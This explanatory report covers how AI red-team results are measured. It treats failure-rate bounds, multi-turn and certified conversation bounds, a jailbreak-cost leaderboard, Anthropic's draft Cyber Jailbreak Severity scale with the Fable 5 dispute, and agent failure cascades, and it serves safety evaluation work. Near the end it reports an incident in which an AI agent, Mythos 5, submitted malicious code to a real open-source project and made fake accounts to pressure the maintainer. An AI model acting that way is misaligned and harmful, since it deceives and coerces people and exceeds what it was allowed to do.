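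Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers from Llama 2 to each of 100 requests at many different settings for how random the answers should be. As the answers became more random, the share of requests with at least one success rose, even though the average success rate per try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance per try to a small one, which gives a large chance of at least one success in 49 tries.

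Evaluators who look only at a model's most likely answer to each prompt miss this risk. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) found that the more capable the model, the more this practice understates the risk.

A model can also fail at any turn of a conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested each of eight models in 500 three-turn conversations in which a user says they plan to self-treat. The table shows how often four of the models gave an unsafe answer. The last column is calculated from the three separate rates, assuming failures are independent.

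| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | At least one turn | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 35.6% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 49.0% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 58.8% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 74.2% | 88% |

Failures cluster in the same conversations, so an estimate that assumes they are independent is too high for every model. But a test that stopped after the first turn would have missed more than half of the unsafe conversations. GPT-5.4 began 396 conversations safely, and 267 of them later became unsafe.

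However failures at different turns depend on each other, the chance of at least one unsafe answer can't exceed the sum of the chances at each turn (*TRACE*, 2026). For Grok 4.3, this sum is 52.6%. The bound is more useful when failures are rare. For example, if each of 20 turns has a 0.1% risk, the total risk is at most 2%.

### What a clean result proves

Red teams often find no failures, especially for the most severe harms. A system that fails at rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the exact upper bound on p that Lonkar uses for gates. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

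A model that passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench has a failure rate below about 0.57%, or 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. The true rate could be far lower, but 520 prompts are too few to show that.

The bound is weaker when the outcomes of different prompts are dependent. Suppose the 520 prompts are 52 requests in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings always succeed or fail together. The evaluator then has only 52 independent tests, and the bound rises to 5.6%. With milder dependence, such as clusters of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each, the design effect is 3.4 and the bound is about 2%. Kaur warns that using an effective number of tests in the formula is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that lets the failure rate vary between clusters.

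Kaur also works out how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares a worse model, which fails at rate p, with a better one, which fails at a lower rate rp. After n clean tests, the evaluator should multiply the odds that the model is the worse one by

((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^n

With r = 0.5 and 520 prompts, the odds fall by a factor of about 14 if p is 1%, but only 1.3 if p is 0.1%. Cutting the odds by a factor of F takes roughly ln F / (p(1 − r)) clean tests.

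| Failure rate of the worse model | Clean tests to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The severity of the harm determines which column to use. A regulator who starts with even odds that the model is safe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the last column. The worst harms therefore need the most tests, and they are probably also the rarest, which raises the number further.

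Whether a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result depends on the failure rate. Suppose a model takes 520 tests, and it is either a worse model that fails at rate p or a better one that fails half as often. The two results carry equal weight when p is about 0.13%, and the failure is stronger evidence when p is lower. When p is 1%, a single failure suggests that the model is the better one, because the worse model would fail about five times on average and the better one between two and three times.

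That reasoning applies only to failure rates. If a red team can reproduce an answer with working instructions for a nerve agent, it has shown that the model can give them, however many other tests the model passes. One such answer should be enough to fail the model at a gate on catastrophic harm.

Kaur's analysis also shows why a high attack success rate doesn't make an attack a good test. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5. Red teams usually report how often an attack succeeds, but not how often it succeeds against models they would consider acceptable.

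Kaur audited eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 items each. On seven of the eight, a model that fails 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing every item by luck. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of passing all of AdvBench by luck. Comparing models is harder. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, the suites have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference, and a test would need about 3,700 prompts per model to raise that chance to 80%.

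These figures assume particular failure rates and independent prompts, so the real suites are probably weaker. In nine safety disclosures from AI companies, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the disclosures gave the information on dependence needed to correct the bound.

### Certified bounds for conversations

A fixed list of prompts covers very few of the conversations a model might have. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) at the University of Illinois and Amazon instead define a large set of possible conversations and sample from it at random. They had three language models write questions related to each of 68 dangerous goals, kept 100 questions per goal, and linked those with similar meanings. They set four rules for drawing a sequence of questions, including one that takes the model's refusals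 into account.

For each goal and rule, a sample of 50 conversations was used to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the chance that a random conversation produces a catastrophic answer. For each model, the table gives the median interval across goals under the rule that produced the highest risk.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3–16.5% | 0.1–10.6% |
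| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 65.2–89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% |

All the models in the table are from 2024 and 2025. The lower ends of the intervals are more useful than the upper ends because they show that some models fail often. With so few conversations, the upper ends can't establish that a model is safe. Even with no failures in 50 conversations, the upper bound is 7.1%. This is slightly above the rule-of-three estimate of 3/50, or 6%, because a two-sided interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

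Wang and colleagues' certified intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the GPT-4o judge or for conversations outside the chosen set. An attacker also has no reason to draw conversations at random. Because each entry is a median, a model may do much worse on particular goals.

The researchers argue that fixed tests underestimate risk. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound was more than 5 percentage points above the failure rate on single questions in 157 of 160 cases. Some of that gap must come from the extra chances to fail in a longer conversation. When compared with fixed five-question conversations, the lower bound was more than 5 points higher in only 22 cases.

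A safety guarantee for a whole conversation can also be derived from a guarantee for each turn. If a model answers safely with at least 99% probability at every turn, whatever came before, it stays safe for 50 turns with at least 60% probability. This simple guarantee shrinks exponentially as conversations get longer, so *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) shows how to get tighter ones from the structure of conversations.

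*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) presents a method that avoids sampling error for a single prompt. A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible answer, so the method searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. If the answers it finds have a total probability of 0.01%, the model's chance of answering harmfully is at least 0.01%, provided that the classifier labelled them correctly. The method can prove that a rare danger exists even when thousands of ordinary samples would include no harmful answers, but it can't prove that a prompt is safe, because the search may have missed some.

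### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that scores each model by its weakest point. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each.

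The team built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full 72. The headline cost per universal jailbreak is the amount spent on the random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks among them.

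| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, because it counts a jailbreak as successful if it works in at least one domain, and it reports none that worked in biology on Grok 4.5.

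The announcement also gives a price of $24 for Grok's weakest domain, cyber. This is lower than the overall price because a jailbreak that works in three domains counts in each domain's figure but only once overall.

Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of finding a first jailbreak and confirming that it is reliable. This estimate gives less weight to jailbreaks that are variations on one idea. On Grok, the cost is highest for cyber, at $206, and lowest for chemical threats, at $102, among the four domains where they found jailbreaks. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but Grok's weakest domain depends on which method is used.

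The floor of about $14,000 comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, then with 95% confidence no more than about 0.3% of all combinations do. But there are over 100 million possible combinations, so about 300,000 could still work. The floor for biology is the same on the two weak models as on the two strong ones, so it reflects the size of the test rather than the strength of the safeguards.

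Errors by the automated graders make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. Compared with human labels, the graders missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the other answers as successful. Under the judge formula, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to get an expected score of 75%.

In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes, so an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and wouldn't count as a universal jailbreak. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. It can't be the full explanation, because FAR.AI found ten in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The graders must therefore miss fewer successes for some attacks than for others.

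The threshold measures how many requests a jailbreak works on, not how much harm it does. An attack that succeeds on 53 of the 72 requests doesn't meet it, and neither does one that succeeds only on the most dangerous request. Judging a single jailbreak's severity requires a separate scale, such as Cyber Jailbreak Severity.

A model can have no known universal jailbreak and still give many harmful answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. The most successful automated attack succeeded on 6.1% of the requests against Fable 5 and 11.5% against Opus 4.8. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model, but it searched for a single fixed attack that works on most requests and excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

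Timm and colleagues also note that they didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, and that their prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They present the test as a minimum standard, so passing it doesn't certify that a model is secure.

### Should the worst result decide?

An attacker can choose the model, the request and the method, and needs only one combination that works. An average success rate over many attacks includes ineffective ones that a competent attacker would skip. Averaging across companies has the same problem. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will try another, so public safety depends heavily on the weakest capable model that people can reach. Strong safeguards on two other models do little to stop an attacker who can use Grok.

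An average is still the better measure of harm that people encounter by accident, such as when a patient asks a chatbot a single question.

The main objection to worst-case scores is that they depend on the testers. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. Timm and colleagues found that the expert's attacks mostly did better against the same weak points. Across models and domains, the expert's success rates correlated at 0.93 with those of random search. So the ranking may be fairly robust, even though the level of risk depends heavily on who is attacking.

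Worst-case scores can also hide progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that the institute's testers broke every system they tried, so a pass-fail score would be the same for all of them. But for some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Measuring the time or money an attacker needs captures this progress while keeping the focus on the weakest point.

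A worst-case score means little unless the testers publish how much testing they did. If FAR.AI had stopped after 50 random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would have had about a 40% chance of finding no universal jailbreak.

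## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale for rating how much damage a jailbreak could do. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It follows the example of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws in programs. A red team can also report how often a jailbreak works and how much effort it takes to find, but neither figure measures potential damage.

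### How the software industry rates flaws

CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0.0 to 10.0. As *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) explains, version 3.1 bases the score on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part. The score also depends on the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether the attacker can read data, change it or stop the system working.

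FIRST, the international association of security teams that maintains the standard, assigns each impact a value of 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. Version 3.1 combines the three values as

combined impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

SHARP combines its harm scores in the same way. The values aren't probabilities here either, but the formula keeps low scores from hiding a severe impact, as they can in an average. One high impact and two zeros give 0.56, while their mean is 0.19. Each further impact adds less, so two high impacts give 0.81 and three give 0.91. Three low impacts give 0.53, almost as much as one high impact.

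For a flaw that harms only the component containing it, the score is 6.42 times the combined impact plus up to 3.9 points for how easy the flaw is to exploit, rounded up to the next tenth. An easily exploited flaw can therefore score higher than one with greater impact. A flaw that gives an attacker complete control but is as hard as possible to exploit scores 6.0 (medium), while a flaw with three low impacts that anyone can exploit over the internet scores 7.3 (high). A flaw with no impact is always given a score of 0, because otherwise it could score up to 3.9 for ease of exploitation alone.

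Critics of version 3.1 complained that the formula was complicated and counterintuitive, and that it rated too many flaws as high or critical. FIRST dropped the formula for version 4.0, released in 2023. It sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 groups, had experts compare examples from different groups, and used the comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe. It then spread the groups over the 0 to 10 scale and made small adjustments within each one. Experts could therefore judge whole flaws without having to assign a separate value to, for example, a high impact on confidentiality. The ranking has a better basis than the one in version 3.1, but a score of 8 still doesn't mean twice as much damage as a score of 4. Version 4.0 has been slow to replace 3.1 in research and in databases of flaws.

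The answers used to calculate a score can affect it more than the formula does. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code < 2.1.2* (2026) is a database entry on a flaw that let attackers escape the restricted environment of Anthropic's programming tool. It lists a score of 10.0 under version 3.0 and 7.7 under version 4.0. The version 4.0 score is based on the answers that the attack needs special conditions, needs some action by a user, and doesn't harm other systems. The version 3.0 score is based on the opposite answer on all three points. Putting the version 4.0 answers into the version 3.0 formula gives 7.5, so most of the drop seems to come from the answers.

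CVSS rates flaws one at a time, but attackers often chain them. FIRST's guidance for version 3.1 lets analysts score a chain as a separate item. In its example, one flaw gives full control to someone who already has an account on the machine, and scores 7.8. Another lets an outsider run code with low impact if a user cooperates, and scores 6.3. An attacker who gets in through the second flaw can then use the first without having an account, so the chain combines the second flaw's easier access with the first's greater impact and scores 8.8. FIRST asks analysts to list the separate scores next to the chain's score.

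### The dispute over Fable 5

AI developers and governments had no agreed scale for jailbreak severity in June 2026, when one jailbreak led the US government to restrict a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted partners in cyber defence could use Mythos.

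Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

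In Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

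Anthropic also argues that the jailbreak only unlocked behaviour the company had blocked as a precaution. Fable's safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that got past the classifiers every time would have a 100% attack success rate, but it would do almost no harm if it unlocked only routine work within that margin.

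Some security experts doubted that a bypass had happened. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the argument that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that a model that could not answer them would be worse at fixing bugs.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report but weaker evidence about the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers might have found harder vulnerabilities with the same technique if they had tried it on harder targets. A fair comparison must also give every model the same hints, because telling a weaker model which file to examine does part of the search for it.

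Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

### Four axes and one sum

The draft scale came out of this dispute. Anthropic developed it with companies in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes.

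| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

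Capability gain concerns skill in cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that took an expert prompter a week to operate but produced work that would impress a professional hacker would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

Evaluators add the four scores, and the sum determines the level: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). CVSS uses the same five words for its bands. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

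*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of the company's examples, one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. This gate works in the opposite direction from the one in the British driving test, where a single serious fault fails the driver. The scale therefore depends heavily on evaluators judging capability gain correctly. If they give a zero to a jailbreak that deserved a 1, it gets CJS-0 even if it is public, easy to use and works on everything.

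Two of the axes, capability gain and ease of weaponization, also overlap. Suppose a jailbreak produces a list of 50 vulnerabilities, of which only one is real. Its capability gain falls because the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the real one. If the attacker also has to run the prompt repeatedly to get anything useful, ease of weaponization falls too. Unreliable output then lowers the total twice. This would make the jailbreak look less dangerous, whereas double counting usually makes a system look worse than it is.

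### When adding the scores works

Suppose the harm a jailbreak could cause is roughly the product of four quantities: how much it helps with one task, how many tasks it helps with, how many people could turn it into an attack, and how likely they are to get hold of it. As with the ratings in ISO 26262, adding the scores ranks jailbreaks correctly by harm if every point on every axis multiplies the corresponding quantity by the same factor.

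Anthropic describes the final levels as "logarithmic in spirit", but the axes also have to be logarithmic, with steps of equal size. Two hypothetical jailbreaks show what happens if they aren't.

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Jailbreak B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Jailbreak A gives expert attackers a great deal of help, but it is hard to use and almost nobody could find it. Jailbreak B adds little to existing tools, but more people could find and use it. They have the same sum, so they get the same initial level wherever the boundaries between levels lie.

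If each point on every axis triples the harm, A and B are equally harmful, since both come to 3⁵, or 243. But if a point of capability gain multiplies harm by 10 and a point on any other axis only doubles it, A comes to 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000 and B to 10 × 2⁴ = 160. A is then 125 times as harmful, but the sum still treats them as equal because B's points for easy discovery offset its low capability gain.

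The larger factor for capability gain seems more realistic to me than equal steps only if the top of that axis covers attacks on whole industries, and nobody has measured whether it does.

Evaluators could check the scale's sums using the ranking methods behind CVSS 4.0. Experts would compare pairs of whole jailbreaks, and evaluators would see whether the sums put them in the same order.

The gate fits a logarithmic scale. A score of 0 for breadth means that the jailbreak works on one vulnerability, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A score of 0 for discoverability means a small but nonzero chance of discovery. But no capability gain means a quantity of zero, which has no logarithm. The product of the four quantities is then zero whatever the other three are, and adding the scores gives the same result only with a special rule.

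### Judgement above the floor

The level from the sum is a floor. Evaluators may raise it if they think that it understates the real danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising a level:

- a particular output is dangerous enough to demand a response by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software
- the developer has no way to fix the problem soon
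- the jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially worse risk

Under the rule about dangerous outputs, evaluators can base a jailbreak's rating on its worst result. A jailbreak that works once in a thousand tries on one target would score low for breadth and ease, but evaluators could still rate it as critical if that one success revealed a flaw as serious as Log4Shell, the 2021 vulnerability in a logging tool used in programs worldwide.

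None of the four axes measures whether anyone is already using a jailbreak, so evaluators would also need to judge this separately. *Redeploying Fable 5* gives the example of a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, and promises that Anthropic would start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity.

*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a framework for AI systems that test networks by attacking them, takes the opposite approach and caps CVSS 3.1 scores according to what the system has shown it can do. If the system triggers a database error without extracting any data, the finding can't score above 6.9. The framework records the worst case as a separate score. A cap helps a client decide which proven flaws to fix first, but a developer worried about missing a catastrophe is better served by a floor.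 Keeping both scores would serve either purpose.

A floor lets evaluators correct ratings only upward, so ratings will be too high on average if corrections would otherwise go both ways. That bias is reasonable if a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, but it still has a downside, as the 18 days without Fable 5 showed.

The floor also gives less protection against a biased developer than it seems to, because a developer who can't lower the final level can still give capability gain a lower score before adding up the total.

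### Jailbreaks that combine

The scale accounts for dependence only through its rule on linked findings, which has no formula. For example, one jailbreak might get a request past the classifiers but not past the model's own refusal, while another persuades the model to answer but the classifiers block the reply. Neither gives an attacker anything alone, so both have zero capability gain and get CJS-0, even though an attacker who combined them might get everything the safeguards are meant to block.

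It is unclear whether evaluators could use their judgement to raise either rating, since scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. Even if they could, raising both to CJS-3 would make one attack look like two severe findings. FIRST's approach to chains works better here. Evaluators could leave the two jailbreaks at CJS-0 and rate the combination as a third item with its own capability gain.

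The scale gives no total for a model, and a count of findings at each level would not show which findings share a cause. If ten CJS-2 jailbreaks exploit the same gap in a classifier, one repair may stop all ten. A developer with ten unrelated CJS-2 jailbreaks would have the same count but ten problems to fix.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, so a jailbreak's rating can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with the Log4Shell vulnerability. In two examples set in December 2021, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and uses it to find the flaw when no other tool can. The capability gain is real, so the jailbreak is severe. In a third example, someone uses a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

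Log4Shell's CVSS base score was 10.0 in 2021 and is still 10.0, because a base score describes what a flaw allows on an unpatched system. A CJS level instead describes what a jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing options, so it means little without the date and a list of the tools that evaluators used for comparison.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) avoids the moving baseline by grading what an AI-generated attack tool enables and how much work remains. At the lowest level, the tool only shows that a bug exists, for example by crashing a program, and an expert would need major new research to turn it into an attack. At a higher level, the tool already gives dangerous access but needs further engineering. A working Log4Shell exploit would presumably get the same grade in any year. This makes models easier to compare over time, but the scale would also rate abilities as severe even when every attacker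 already has them.

The best argument for a moving baseline is that blocking a widely available ability mostly hurts defenders. They lose a tool for finding and fixing flaws, while attackers use a different model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the related point that an ability considered advanced today may later become common defensive practice. The Forum is a non-profit whose supporters include the AI companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

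A moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in danger, which the Forum calls "risk creep" in its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Suppose developers release ten models, and jailbreaking each one helps attackers 20% more than jailbreaking the one before. Each gain looks modest, but attackers end up with 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as much help as they had before the ten releases. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase, but the Forum objects that it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on. The Forum left the choice of baseline open.

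If two companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can point out that attackers could get the same help from the other's model. Both jailbreaks then have zero capability gain, even though attackers would lose that help if both companies fixed their models. Rating one jailbreak at a time can't detect this dependent failure between companies. Evaluators could add a second rating against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a particular date, and track the difference between the two ratings.

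### 0DIN's older score

0DIN, a programme run by Mozilla that pays researchers for jailbreaks, already had a scale from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* presents it as a measure of how severe a jailbreak tactic is. The score is a weighted sum of four quantities between 0 and 1:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V and M reflect how many companies and models the tactic works on. R reflects how many subjects it works for, and F reflects how closely the answers match what a real attacker would need.

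A weighted sum lets wide reach make up for poor answers. A tactic that works on everything but produces only a tenth of the necessary detail scores 7.3, while one that produces perfect answers on every subject but reaches only a tenth of the companies and models scores 6.4. 0DIN limits this by accepting a submission for payment only if the answer scores at least 70% on the relevant test.

0DIN's original tests covered methamphetamine, nerve agents, the text of *Harry Potter* and censorship of the Tiananmen Square massacre. The formula does not include how bad the harm would be, so an excellent answer about nerve agents adds no more to the score than an excellent copy of *Harry Potter*. Attackers often reuse one technique on several subjects, which is a good reason to measure breadth, so 0DIN later expanded the tests to seven, adding fentanyl and anthrax among others.

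0DIN also gives a tactic a higher score if it works on many companies' models, whereas Anthropic's CJS can put the capability gain at zero if other models will give the same help. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding which techniques the whole industry should study, and CJS for deciding whether one company has to act immediately.

### Who does the grading

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. A scale shared by competing companies would at least stop each of them from inventing a definition of "severe" after a jailbreak appears.

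A shared scale leaves open who applies it. Anthropic wrote the draft just after it lost access to its own customers because of a jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, that jailbreak gave close to zero capability gain, so it would probably have rated CJS-0 or CJS-1 on the draft scale. Anthropic may well be right, but a developer in that position has an obvious interest in a low rating.

FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers. Its head, Gleave, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these companies listen when outside testers report a finding, but they dispute how severe it is, decide alone how long a fix will take and don't guarantee that they will act.

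Defenders of a common scale can reply that it makes such disputes easier to resolve. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that developers will never eliminate jailbreaks, so they need a standard way to decide which to deal with first, just as the software industry needed one for software flaws. A CVSS score comes with a string of letters that records every answer behind it, so a reader can tell that Tenable's two scores rest on different assumptions. If developers published the four axis scores with each CJS level, a tester who disagreed could identify which judgement they disputed. In the Fable 5 case, that would have been capability gain, and the government could have asked a third party to repeat the comparison with weaker models.

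An independent grader would be better still. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A company might then no longer grade its own jailbreaks, but its competitors would have a similar interest in low ratings.

The draft also covers only cyberattacks. Its axes could apply to other dangers, but the moving baseline would need more care. Log4Shell is less dangerous now partly because defenders have patched most of the affected software. No similar fix exists for a nerve agent, so a recipe for one remains as deadly as when it first appeared. A jailbreak that reveals the recipe may still add little if it is already available elsewhere.

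## Agent runs in which one failure causes others

A jailbreak rating covers one technique at a time, but an AI agent can do damage over hundreds of steps without anyone attacking it. Each step depends on earlier ones. If an agent opens the wrong file at the start of a task, it may summarise that file accurately and email the summary to the right person, but still give the user a wrong answer.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a new mistake at each of 50 steps. If a mistake spoils only its own step, 99% of steps go well on average. If it also spoils every later step, 78% go well. In both cases 60.5% of runs contain no mistake, so the lower step score comes entirely from counting the later steps that a mistake spoils.

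Scoring each step also gives more weight to early mistakes when mistakes carry forward. In a 50-step run, a mistake at step 2 spoils 49 steps, while a mistake at step 50 spoils only one. But the last step is often an action the agent can't undo, such as making a payment or sending an email. A harmless early mistake can therefore lower the score far more than a fraudulent transfer at the end.

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) say that agents need different tests from chatbots partly because some of their actions can't be undone. A filter can block a harmful sentence, but it can't recall a sent email. They also describe a cascade of failures that can happen without an attacker. When an agent's working memory fills up, software replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary, which may leave out an instruction such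 as "confirm before acting". If it does, the agent takes every later step without that rule.

### One wrong account and five failed checks

In a hypothetical example, a customer asks a bank's AI agent to refund a duplicate charge. The agent opens the account of another customer with the same name and carries on as if it were the right one. In a second run of the same task, the agent opens the right account but is careless about procedure.

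| Check | Wrong-account run | Careless run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirms the customer's identity | pass | fail |
| 2. Opens the right account | fail | pass |
| 3. Refunds the right charge | fail | pass |
| 4. Pays the right person | fail | pass |
| 5. Keeps other customers' data private | fail | pass |
| 6. Updates the right record | fail | pass |
| 7. Stays within its payment limit | pass | fail |
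| 8. Logs what it did | pass | fail |

All five failures in the first run come from one mistake, and they lead to two harms. The money goes to the wrong person, and the customer who asked for the refund receives a list of a stranger's transactions. The careless run contains three unrelated mistakes but only one harm, an apology payment above the agent's limit. The other two mistakes cause no harm because the customer turns out to be genuine and nobody needs the missing log.

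| What the evaluator counts | Wrong-account run | Careless run |
|---|---|---|
| Failed checks | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Failed runs | 1 | 1 |
| First failures | 1 | 1 |
| Original mistakes | 1 | 3 |
| Separate harms | 2 | 1 |

The careless run has fewer failed checks than the first run but more original mistakes. The two runs tie on first failures only because that count ignores the careless agent's second and third mistakes, which its first mistake did not cause. Counting harms ranks the runs in the same order as counting failed checks, but only by coincidence. If the evaluator added ten more checks that depend on the account, the first run would fail 15 checks and still cause the same two harms.

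As with the filter that missed requests in Welsh, an engineer should count the original mistakes, while an evaluator calculating a safety score should count the harms. The evaluator can then divide the severity-weighted harms by the number of runs, since separate runs are usually the closest thing to independent trials.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could attack a simulated computer network. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

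UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |

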